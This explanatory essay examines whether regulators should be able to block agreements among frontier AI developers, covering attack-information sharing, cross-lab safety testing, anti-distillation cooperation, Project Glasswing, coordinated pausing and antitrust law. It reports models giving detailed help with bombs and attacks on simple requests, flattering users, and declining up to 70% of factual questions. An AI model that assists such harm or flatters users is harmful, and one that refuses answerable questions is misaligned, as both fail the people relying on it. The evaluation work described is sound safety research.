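# Government power to block private agreements between AI developers that affect the public

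## What do AI developers agree with one another, and who else is affected?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they also make agreements with one another. They exchange warnings about attacks, test each other's models, and give chosen partners access to systems they withhold from everyone else. Since 2026, some have talked about slowing their work down together. These agreements can affect others who have not consented to them, including the companies' customers, their competitors and the people an accident would hurt. In many industries, a government body can block private agreements or require changes to them to protect such outsiders. Whether one should have this power over AI developers is an open question in competition law and AI policy.

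Most of the companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. Examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A third party is anyone who is affected by an agreement but did not sign it, such as a customer, a rival, or a member of the public who has never used a chatbot. An externality is a cost or benefit of the agreement that falls on third parties.

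Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained externalities with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a brake part that could lengthen their stopping distance. Faulty brakes endanger the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. The harm to those outside the car is a negative externality, and the protection they get from good brakes is a positive one. Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, expected companies to spend too little on preventing the harm and providing the benefit, because companies bear only part of the harm and receive only part of the benefit. Carmakers could make pedestrians safer by agreeing to share brake-test results, or less safe by agreeing not to compete on braking distance.

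Two kinds of agreement between AI developers matter most. In a pooling arrangement, developers share resources such as computing power, research, security findings or access to a model. In a pacing agreement, they limit how fast they make their models more capable, and the strictest version is a complete pause.

Disapproval power is legal authority to stop a private agreement from taking effect or staying in effect, or to allow it only on conditions. Suppose two developers plan to share computing power for safety tests. A regulator with this power could block the plan, or could require the companies to open their computing facility to smaller firms and never discuss prices there. An exemption, by contrast, shields the plan from antitrust law, which prohibits agreements and conduct that harm competition, so a court could no longer stop it on those grounds. A legislature that grants an exemption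 therefore removes some protection for third parties unless it provides a replacement.

A bill before the US Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would exempt cooperation among developers on six listed kinds of AI security risk from antitrust law. Two senators and two representatives introduced it on July 23, 2026. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and they would have to notify the Department of Justice before jointly delaying a model. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risks worse, even if the companies meant well. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* rates abuse of these protections as highly unlikely, but it was written by people whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, so it is not a neutral assessment.

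### Sharing warnings about attacks

The longest-running of the current pooling arrangements goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange three sorts of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

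- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety limits) or data poisoning (the planting of harmful material in what a model learns from);
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Members share voluntarily, and only with one another. A flaw that one company's researchers find may also affect other companies' models, and a member that hears of it can repair its own model before an attacker exploits it. By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the channel to develop test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses.

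Outsiders have little information to check this against. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the sharing works. A participant in the online exchange *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the members would enforce it.

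Still, the main effect on third parties is probably good. People who use the members' models, and people whom a misused model could harm, are safer when a company fixes a vulnerability sooner. Developers outside the Forum and those who depend on them are worse off, because an attacker whose jailbreak has been blocked at six companies can try a seventh that never got the warning. Just Security notes that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

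Some secrecy is unavoidable because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers as well as defenders. That justifies keeping the list from the public, but not from a rival developer with decent security. The Frontier Model Forum seems to agree, since it plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

### Testing each other's models

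In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Each company switched off some of the outer safety filters on its service so the other could see how the model itself behaved. They exchanged results to avoid serious misunderstandings, then published in parallel on August 27.

Anthropic's testers used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst results for two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about making drugs and bombs or planning attacks on sporting events, and in most such cases a simple direct request was enough. OpenAI's specialised reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models. Every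 model except o3, from both companies, tended to some degree to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI (2025), testing in the other direction, found that Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. On questions designed to tempt a model into making facts up, Anthropic's models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful.

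Both companies learned about faults that their own tests might have missed. Customers also benefited because they could read what a competitor had found wrong with a product, which is usually more useful than the maker's own account. But the companies tested models that were already on sale, so any customers at risk had been at risk for months. OpenAI had also released GPT-5, which the exercise did not cover, before the results came out. Because the companies exchanged results before publishing them, each had a chance to ask the other to soften its findings. There is no sign in the two reports that either did, and both are fairly blunt.

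Felstead considers the restriction to public models a shortcoming and would like companies to test each other's models before release. This would protect the public better, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell. Felstead himself lists access to unreleased models among the exchanges that can weaken competition.

### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but adversarial distillation is done without the provider's permission and against its terms of service. The Hindustan Times, which carried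 the Bloomberg report as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, said that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

The commercial motive is to protect profit. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit, though that figure comes from a single unnamed person who described their findings. There is also a public motive. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that distillation copies a model's capabilities without its safeguards. When a developer then releases the copy for anyone to download, the original maker cannot monitor or block misuse.

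If the cooperation against distillation works, some companies that have never copied anything may face higher prices or a smaller choice of models. Businesses such as Pinterest and Airbnb have been trying out Chinese models because many cost less to run than American ones, as City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reported. It is hard to say how much prices might rise, because outsiders don't know how far the low prices depend on distillation and how far on cheaper engineering.

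So far the cooperation looks narrower than the April headlines suggested. Just Security reports that Meserole has also testified that antitrust worries made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Three companies that compare suspicious accounts are sharing security information, but if they agree on which customers to cut off, they are deciding together whom to serve, and a customer cut off by mistake would have nowhere comparable to go. Asked about the effort in April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would say only that his staff monitor such matters in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

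### Project Glasswing: selected access to a restricted model

In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, the shared resource is a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Instead, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company also promised to share what it learned with the whole industry and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

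These agreements are mostly between a supplier and its customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models, so the agreements are partly between competitors.

The benefit to outsiders may be very large. In the project's first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When a partner repairs its software, everyone who uses that software is safer, even if they paid nothing and signed no agreement. Anthropic acknowledges that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now slower than finding them, so the number found overstates the protection the public has received.

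Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that the project could shut out rivals and might breach antitrust law. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser, while companies that make competing browsers cannot. Once models this strong reach the public, attackers will find the competing browsers easier to break, and customers may switch to Google. CrowdStrike has the same advantage over smaller security firms. Singh also objected that partners exchange technical information and best practices in private, and that nobody had explained how Anthropic decided what counted as critical. She also doubted the project's premise, noting that OpenAI once held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it warned of did not follow its release. She wanted the Justice Department to examine the project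 and set limits rather than shut it down. The limits could cover, for example, how long the exclusivity lasts and whether partners may use the model to improve their commercial products. These would be conditions in the sense defined above, though the partners would have to ask for the review themselves.

Anthropic's June 2026 expansion announcement does not mention Singh but serves as a reply. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards that could reliably stop criminals from using such a model. It expected many other companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, and said defenders needed the time before then. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare. Meserole told Congress that small and poorly funded operators in such sectors are among the most exposed to AI-assisted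 attacks. Just Security gives another reason for restricting the release, which is that wider access would have let foreign developers distil the model sooner.

These are good reasons for keeping Mythos from the general public in the spring of 2026, but they explain less well why one company got it and a direct competitor did not. Anthropic's stated criterion was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion is a sensible way to reduce harm quickly, but it favours companies that are already large, because they usually own the software that 100 million people depend on. Non-profits such as the Linux Foundation also qualify.

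Singh's objection is weaker than it was in April, but it still has some force. Anthropic now sells the model behind its newest restricted version to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit it in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams can apply for the restricted version. Its price starts at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, compared with $25 for the original preview. A small security firm that had no way to get access in April can now apply, but Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept, and the early partners keep any lead they gained. The harm to rivals that Singh describes is still a prediction, and testing it would require figures on customers won and lost.

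### Coordinated pausing

Pooling arrangements mostly add something, such as a warning, a test or a repaired program. Pacing agreements hold something back. The best-developed design is the one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It ties the pause to test results, so that developers stop when a model turns out to be dangerous and carry on otherwise. Felstead sets out its five steps:

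1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, stops deploying them, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice. They too pause the development and deployment of similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and developers put precautions in place.
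5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

If one company's model proved able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, under this scheme that company would stop, and so would competitors with similar models, even if those models had passed every test so far. This makes the scheme attractive to a cautious company, which could stop without losing its place to a less cautious one, but it also means the agreement has consequences for everybody else.

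Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what binds the developers. Under voluntary pausing, nothing binds them, and each company decides for itself under public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with one another, promising to commission outside tests, notify each other of failures and pause. Under a mutual auditor, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor rather than with the other developers, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure in its own model or another developer's. Under pausing requirements, a law or regulation obliges them all to pause.

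A government power to block agreements would matter only for the pausing agreement and the mutual auditor, which are private bargains. In both, companies and the people they hire would decide which capabilities count as dangerous and when work may resume, and both might violate current antitrust law. If companies pause voluntarily and separately, there is no agreement to block, and if a law compels the pause, a public body has already made the decision.

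A pause has mixed effects on third parties. The general public gains if the pause prevents a disaster, and that benefit could outweigh all the other effects. Customers wait longer for better models, even if their own work has nothing to do with the danger. Outside researchers lose access to findings that the developers hold back. Developers who never signed can catch up, and if they are reckless, the public may end up worse off than with no pause. Anthropic raised this last worry in 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recounts that Anthropic also said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

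It is doubtful that companies would keep to such a bargain. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a critique otherwise friendly to the idea, argues that *Coordinated Pausing* leaves key problems of feasibility unsolved; developers who fear falling behind need to know clearly what they would get in return for pausing. An open letter in 2023 asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. The idea gained more support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down and OpenAI's supported the call, according to Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Some third parties have already objected: AI users in Florida and California are suing over what they allege is an illegal agreement to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal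 To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

### Who gains and who pays

Many of the entries in this table are expectations about likely effects, and those for a coordinated pause all are.

| Agreement | The parties | Customers | Rivals outside | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings about flaws and threats | Repair their models sooner | Get safer models from members | Miss the warnings unless members let them in | Faces fewer attacks through members' models; attackers may switch to other models |
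| Testing each other's models | Find faults they had missed; learn about a competitor | Can read a competitor's findings | Can use published results, but nobody tests their models in return | Gains from early repairs; loses if closer contact weakens competition |
| Cooperation against copying | Protect their revenue and technical lead | May pay more or have less choice | Copiers lose a cheap method; honest firms risk wrongful suspicion | Faces fewer powerful models without safeguards |
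| Selected access to a restricted model | Partners secure their software first; the developer chooses who they are | Partners' customers gain early; others wait | Stay exposed for longer and may lose business | Gains from safer common software; stays at risk where operators lack access |
| Coordinated pause | Gain time for safety work without falling behind each other; lose sales | Wait longer for better models | Can catch up if they keep working | Faces less risk if the pause holds, and possibly more if reckless developers take the lead |

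## Why might the companies' own consent not be enough?

When two companies sign an agreement, each presumably expects to benefit, but their consent is no evidence that the agreement will benefit anyone else. Outsiders' absence from the contract might still not matter, because in principle they could negotiate their own deal with the companies.

### Could outsiders buy their own protection?

This idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Most economists had followed Arthur Pigou in thinking that a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move away. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that preventing harm to one side harms the other. Stopping the smoke protects the neighbours but hurts the factory, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

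Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. Adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs an extra $3, and the rancher will keep it only if it earns more than that. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. The third steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size. The law affects who pays whom, but not how much meat or how many crops they produce.

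Coase knew that this works only if bargaining costs nothing. In practice, people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it. Coase did not intend the costless bargain as a theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes it as a convenient fiction that he used to expose the faults in Pigou's approach.

Suppose two AI developers agree to skip an expensive safety test. They gain $100 million between them, but skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $30 billion. Outsiders therefore lose $300 million on average, which leaves society as a whole $200 million worse off. The companies still sign because they come out $100 million ahead.

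By Coase's reasoning, the outsiders should pay the companies to run the test, since any price between $100 million and $300 million would benefit both sides. But if the risk falls evenly on 300 million people, each stands to lose one dollar on average, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Anyone who did pay would also protect everyone who hadn't, so each person has a reason to wait for others to pay.

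Most of the people affected would not know there was something to bargain over. The companies have little reason to announce that they have dropped a test, and an outsider who heard about it would struggle to estimate the danger. Askell and colleagues compare the customers of AI companies with airline passengers, who cannot inspect aviation software, and warn that developers may misjudge the risk too. Some of the harm may fall on future generations, who cannot bargain with a company or punish it.

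When bargaining is this difficult, the outcome is usually whatever the law allows at the start. If the companies may skip the test without asking anyone, they will skip it. Coase thought government regulation was particularly likely to help when a harm, such as smoke, affects many people.

### Good agreements that companies would refuse

Companies can also fail to sign an agreement that would benefit society overall. Suppose the same two developers consider delaying a model to fix a dangerous flaw. They would lose 100 in sales, and the wait would leave their customers 150 worse off. The delay would also remove a 1% chance of the 30,000 accident, which is worth 300 to the people at risk. Society would gain 50 overall, but the companies may refuse to sign because they would lose 100.

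| | Companies | Customers | People at risk | Society | Would the companies sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Skip a test | +100 | 0 | −300 | −200 | Yes |
| B. Delay a model | −100 | −150 | +300 | +50 | Perhaps not |

The companies might sign B anyway, because many of the people who run them care whether their product hurts someone, and because an accident would damage the companies' reputations. But if the companies' own gain decides what they sign, they will sign too many agreements like A and too few like B.

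A regulator with disapproval power could block A, but it could not bring about B if the companies don't sign it. That would take something else, such as a payment to the companies or a law that requires the delay. The power could even do harm if the companies did sign B, because a regulator that looked only at customers would see a loss of 150 and might block the agreement.

Some agreements to slow down are unlike B. Suppose a delay lets the companies keep selling their old models without paying to develop new ones, so that they gain 50. Customers still lose 150, and the delay removes only a 0.1% chance of the accident, which is worth 30. The companies would sign, but society would lose 70 overall.

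The companies' enthusiasm for an agreement is weak evidence that it would benefit the public. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a price war would all be better off if they all stopped, and so would companies racing to cut corners on safety. But customers benefit from a price war, so an agreement to end one would hurt them, whereas an agreement to stop cutting corners would make them safer.

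### What a race does to safety

Companies in a race may want an agreement that none of them would carry out alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
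- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

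Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ on average. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

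s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they all choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

When two bitter rivals compete (n = 2, e = 1) and μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much ground as the entire gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Each rival chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ is 2, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, so both rivals choose complete safety.

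The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows its own capability but not the others', and in the other, every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
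| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes a disaster less likely. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the next one is. When the two are bitter rivals, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

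The model gives a good reason to let racers make agreements. Suppose the two bitter rivals, who know nothing about capabilities, move together from a safety level of 0.5 to 1. Each still has an even chance of winning, but its average payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so both would want to sign. Each would then be tempted to cheat, because it would gain more from a better chance of winning than it would lose from a small secret cut in safety, so they would need some way to check on each other. A regulator that blocked every agreement between rivals would keep these two in a race that neither wants.

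Some kinds of sharing look riskier in light of this model. Developers who exchange jailbreaks learn little about who is winning, but if they tested each other's unreleased models, as Felstead suggests, they might learn a lot. Between bitter rivals, that knowledge could increase the pressure to cut corners. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and the companies may need trust to reach any agreement.

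The model includes no one outside the teams. The teams care about a disaster only because of what it does to them, and the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. If all the teams slow down together, complete safety has no drawback, so they choose the level that the public would also choose. In reality, precautions cost money even when everyone takes them. Companies would probably agree on the safety level that suited them, and would not pay for further precautions that mainly protect other people.

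The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model assumes a single finish line and a large prize for crossing it first. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, and that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

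### What courts do about contracts that harm outsiders

Courts can already refuse to enforce some harmful agreements, but they rarely do. In *Nonparty Interests in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar calls the usual approach the "party primacy norm", under which judges try to carry out what the parties intended, and the parties are often free to ignore everyone else. The limits mostly come from other areas of law. For example, judges won't enforce a criminal conspiracy or an agreement that competition law prohibits.

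Under the public policy doctrine, a court may refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with an important public interest. The *Restatement Second Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, gives the example of a business owner who pays a would-be competitor $50,000 to stay out of the market. The competitor's promise is unenforceable. LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists the factors judges must weigh when no statute settles the question. The factors favouring enforcement are the parties' expectations, what they would lose if the court refused, and any public interest in upholding the deal. The factors against it are the strength of the public policy, whether a refusal would advance that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how closely the misconduct is connected to the disputed term.

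*The Social Cost of Contract* (Hoffman and Hwang, 2021) revived a largely forgotten case about a baby show. In September 1916 the Connecticut Fair Association backed out of the show during a polio epidemic, and Walter Hanford, who was to supply the babies, sued for damages. The contract was clear, and the association could have held the show. But in 1918 the court held that it would not award damages for breaking a contract if carrying it out would actually have endangered public health. Hoffman and Hwang argue that companies cannot sign this defence away in advance. They add that such cases are rare, and that courts almost always enforce contracts even when outsiders get hurt.

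An AI developer could end up in the fair association's position if it promised a partner a new model by a certain date and then discovered that the model could help someone make a pathogen. It could cite the baby-show case and refuse to deliver, but there are so few precedents that its lawyers could not promise it would win.

The doctrine is much less useful against the agreement to skip a test. A contract dispute normally reaches court because one party wants to get out of the contract or get compensation. Both developers are happy with their deal, so neither will sue. Even if a judge declared the deal unenforceable, they could keep following it voluntarily.

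Some legal scholars want courts to go further. *Hushing Contracts* (Hoffman and Lampmann 2019) argues that judges should generally refuse to enforce agreements that hide sexual wrongdoing, and that the public policy doctrine should focus on managing externalities. Aditi Bagchi's *Other People's Contracts* proposes that judges read ambiguous terms in whatever way avoids harming third parties. Ben-Shahar shows that courts already do something similar when they interpret liability insurance broadly so that accident victims get paid. But parties can avoid these rules of interpretation by writing clearer contracts, and AI developers can afford good lawyers. The proposals also depend on somebody bringing a case.

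Hoffman and Hwang describe two other ways to limit the harm that contracts do to the public. A legislature can prohibit contracts on certain subjects, such as the sale of human organs, or a regulator can negotiate with the parties. When United and Continental Airlines merged in 2010, the US Justice Department worried about competition at Newark airport, and Continental agreed to lease 36 take-off and landing slots there to Southwest. But clever parties find ways around fixed prohibitions, regulators slow deals down and make them less certain, and lawsuits are expensive and hard to predict.

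Hoffman and Hwang generally prefer controls that apply before a contract takes effect. They make an exception for contracts that look harmless at first and become dangerous later, since nobody had a reason to stop them at the start. AI agreements could easily be like this, because a model may turn out more capable than anyone expected when the companies signed. A regulator that could act only before an agreement took effect would miss these cases.

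### The case for leaving the companies alone

The most familiar objection to a veto is freedom of contract. People usually understand their own interests better than officials do, and a deal that both sides choose usually benefits both. If an official can undo any deal, companies will make fewer of them, including useful ones like agreements to quickly warn each other about a new attack. Almost every contract also affects somebody who didn't sign it, so if any effect on outsiders justified a veto, the government could veto almost any of them. Hoffman and Hwang's examples include a wedding that takes over part of a public park and Airbnb lettings that push up local rents.

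One answer, from a review of their essay in Jotwell, an online law journal, is that enforcing a contract uses the government's power and the public's money, so freedom of contract can't be the only principle that matters. That is a good reason for a court to refuse to enforce an agreement, but a weaker reason to prohibit one that the companies can carry out without a court. A better answer in that case is that freedom of contract rests on consent, and the people put at risk by the skipped test never consented. This is convincing when the risk is serious physical harm, but not when a rival loses customers to a better product, so the objection based on freedom of contract still counts against a power to block any agreement for any effect on an outsider.

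Another objection is that making companies pay for the damage they cause would be cheaper. In *Contractual Stakeholderism* (2022), Kishanthi Parella proposes a legal duty on companies to consider outsiders whom their contracts put at risk. Suppose the two developers had to pay the whole 30,000 after an accident. Skipping the test would gain them 100 but cost them 300 on average, so they would run it. They would also agree to the delay, which would cost them 100 and save them 300. Liability would therefore prevent the bad agreement and encourage the good one, while a power to block can only prevent the bad one. The companies, rather than an official, would estimate the risk in advance, and they would have a strong reason to get it right.

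A court can't collect 30,000 from companies that have only 5,000. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 costs them 50 on average, which is less than the 100 they gain by skipping the test. In both examples, liability changes the companies' decision only if they and their insurers can pay more than 10,000, or a third of the damage. Askell and colleagues warn that some AI accidents could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. They add that diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are hard to trace to any one company. Liability is probably the better remedy for accidents of ordinary size with a clear cause, but it is much too weak for a catastrophe, and waiting until afterwards to sue is not very attractive anyway.

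The hardest objection to answer is that regulators don't know enough. In the examples the risk is exactly 1%, but in real life nobody would know it. Skipping the test does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of an accident by more than about 0.33 percentage points, and the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.83 points. If the true reduction is 0.8 points, the delay leaves society 10 worse off instead of 50 better off, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster that precisely. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ability to measure such harms was extremely limited, and that regulators who can't assess a risk may be too strict or too lenient. Coase warned against relying on "a fallible administration subject to political pressures", and thought that doing nothing would commonly be the best choice. Another danger is regulatory capture,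 where the regulator ends up serving the companies.

Still, judging one agreement is easier than writing rules for a whole industry, and a regulator can require the companies to hand over what they know, as US merger authorities do. This may be enough when an agreement's harms and benefits differ greatly in size. For the skipped test, the regulator only needs to know whether the added risk is closer to 1% or to 0.1%, which is hard but may be possible to estimate. It doesn't need to distinguish 0.8% from 1%, because the deal is harmful either way.

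An agreement to delay a model is harder to judge than a merger because either decision can do serious harm. A regulator that is unsure about a merger may block it to be safe, since the companies then carry on as before. If it blocks a delay, the model comes out sooner, possibly with a dangerous flaw still in it.

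## What can existing law block, and what does it miss?

Under US antitrust law, a court can order competitors to end an agreement that harms competition, for example by raising prices or leaving customers with less choice. The law protects outsiders mainly from this kind of harm. Companies don't have to file such an agreement with anyone beforehand, so somebody has to find out about it and object.

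Most of the law on agreements between competitors comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw every contract. For example, a developer that rents its computers to one customer for a year can't rent them to another during that year.

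### How a section 1 case works

Whoever brings the case has to prove an agreement. A company that decides alone to delay a model does not violate section 1, however much its customers lose. Neither do companies that merely watch and copy each other, as Felstead (2025) notes. But the agreement doesn't have to be in writing. An understanding between two competitors is enough, and prosecutors in a criminal case don't have to show that the companies acted on it.

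If there is an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Felstead gives two examples that AI developers might think harmless. In the first, two developers set a minimum price for their safest models so that they can afford more safety research. In the second, one developer serves businesses and the other consumers, so that they don't duplicate each other's work. A court would probably condemn both agreements even if the companies meant well.

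Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist without some restraint on competition. The Supreme Court declined for the second reason in a 1984 case about college football, because teams have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players before they can offer a game.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. In a classic English case from 1711, a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise left local people with one fewer baker for a while. The court upheld it because it was limited in time and area, and because bakeries would be hard to sell if the seller could open another next door. Courts also use a shorter "quick look" review for agreements that anyone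 with a basic grasp of economics would expect to hurt customers.

Federal officials who like an agreement cannot make it safe from antitrust suits, because they do not control the other possible plaintiffs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Customers and rivals can sue too, and they bring most antitrust cases. A private plaintiff who wins can collect triple damages, as Felstead points out in his June 2026 article. The AI subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) did not need anyone's permission.

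### Two groups who said they were protecting the public

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, and could discuss the fee only afterwards. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972.

The society replied that price competition was dangerous. It argued that good design takes a lot of expensive testing and calculation, so engineers who had to bid low would do less of this work, and the public might get hurt. AI developers who want to slow down make a very similar argument about their own race.

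The trial court never examined whether low bids had led to unsafe work, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it didn't have to. The Court called the society's safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, judges consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. They do not decide "whether a policy favoring competition is in the public interest", because Congress has already decided that.

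The U.S. Supreme Court also worried that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made. An industry that believes competition is wrong for it can ask Congress for an exemption.

Under the ruling, any engineer could still refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and any client could still choose to pay more for quality. The society could also return to the trial court and ask to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. AI developers may therefore have a better chance of defending an agreement on a specific safety practice than an agreement to compete less.

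The justices reasoned that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers can choose among rival offers. That makes sense when the buyer is the person at risk. But most people who drive over a bridge had no part in choosing its engineer, just as most people whom a misused AI model could harm had no part in choosing its developer. The justices recognised that defective products can hurt the public, but said judges should not try to prevent this by letting manufacturers suppress competition.

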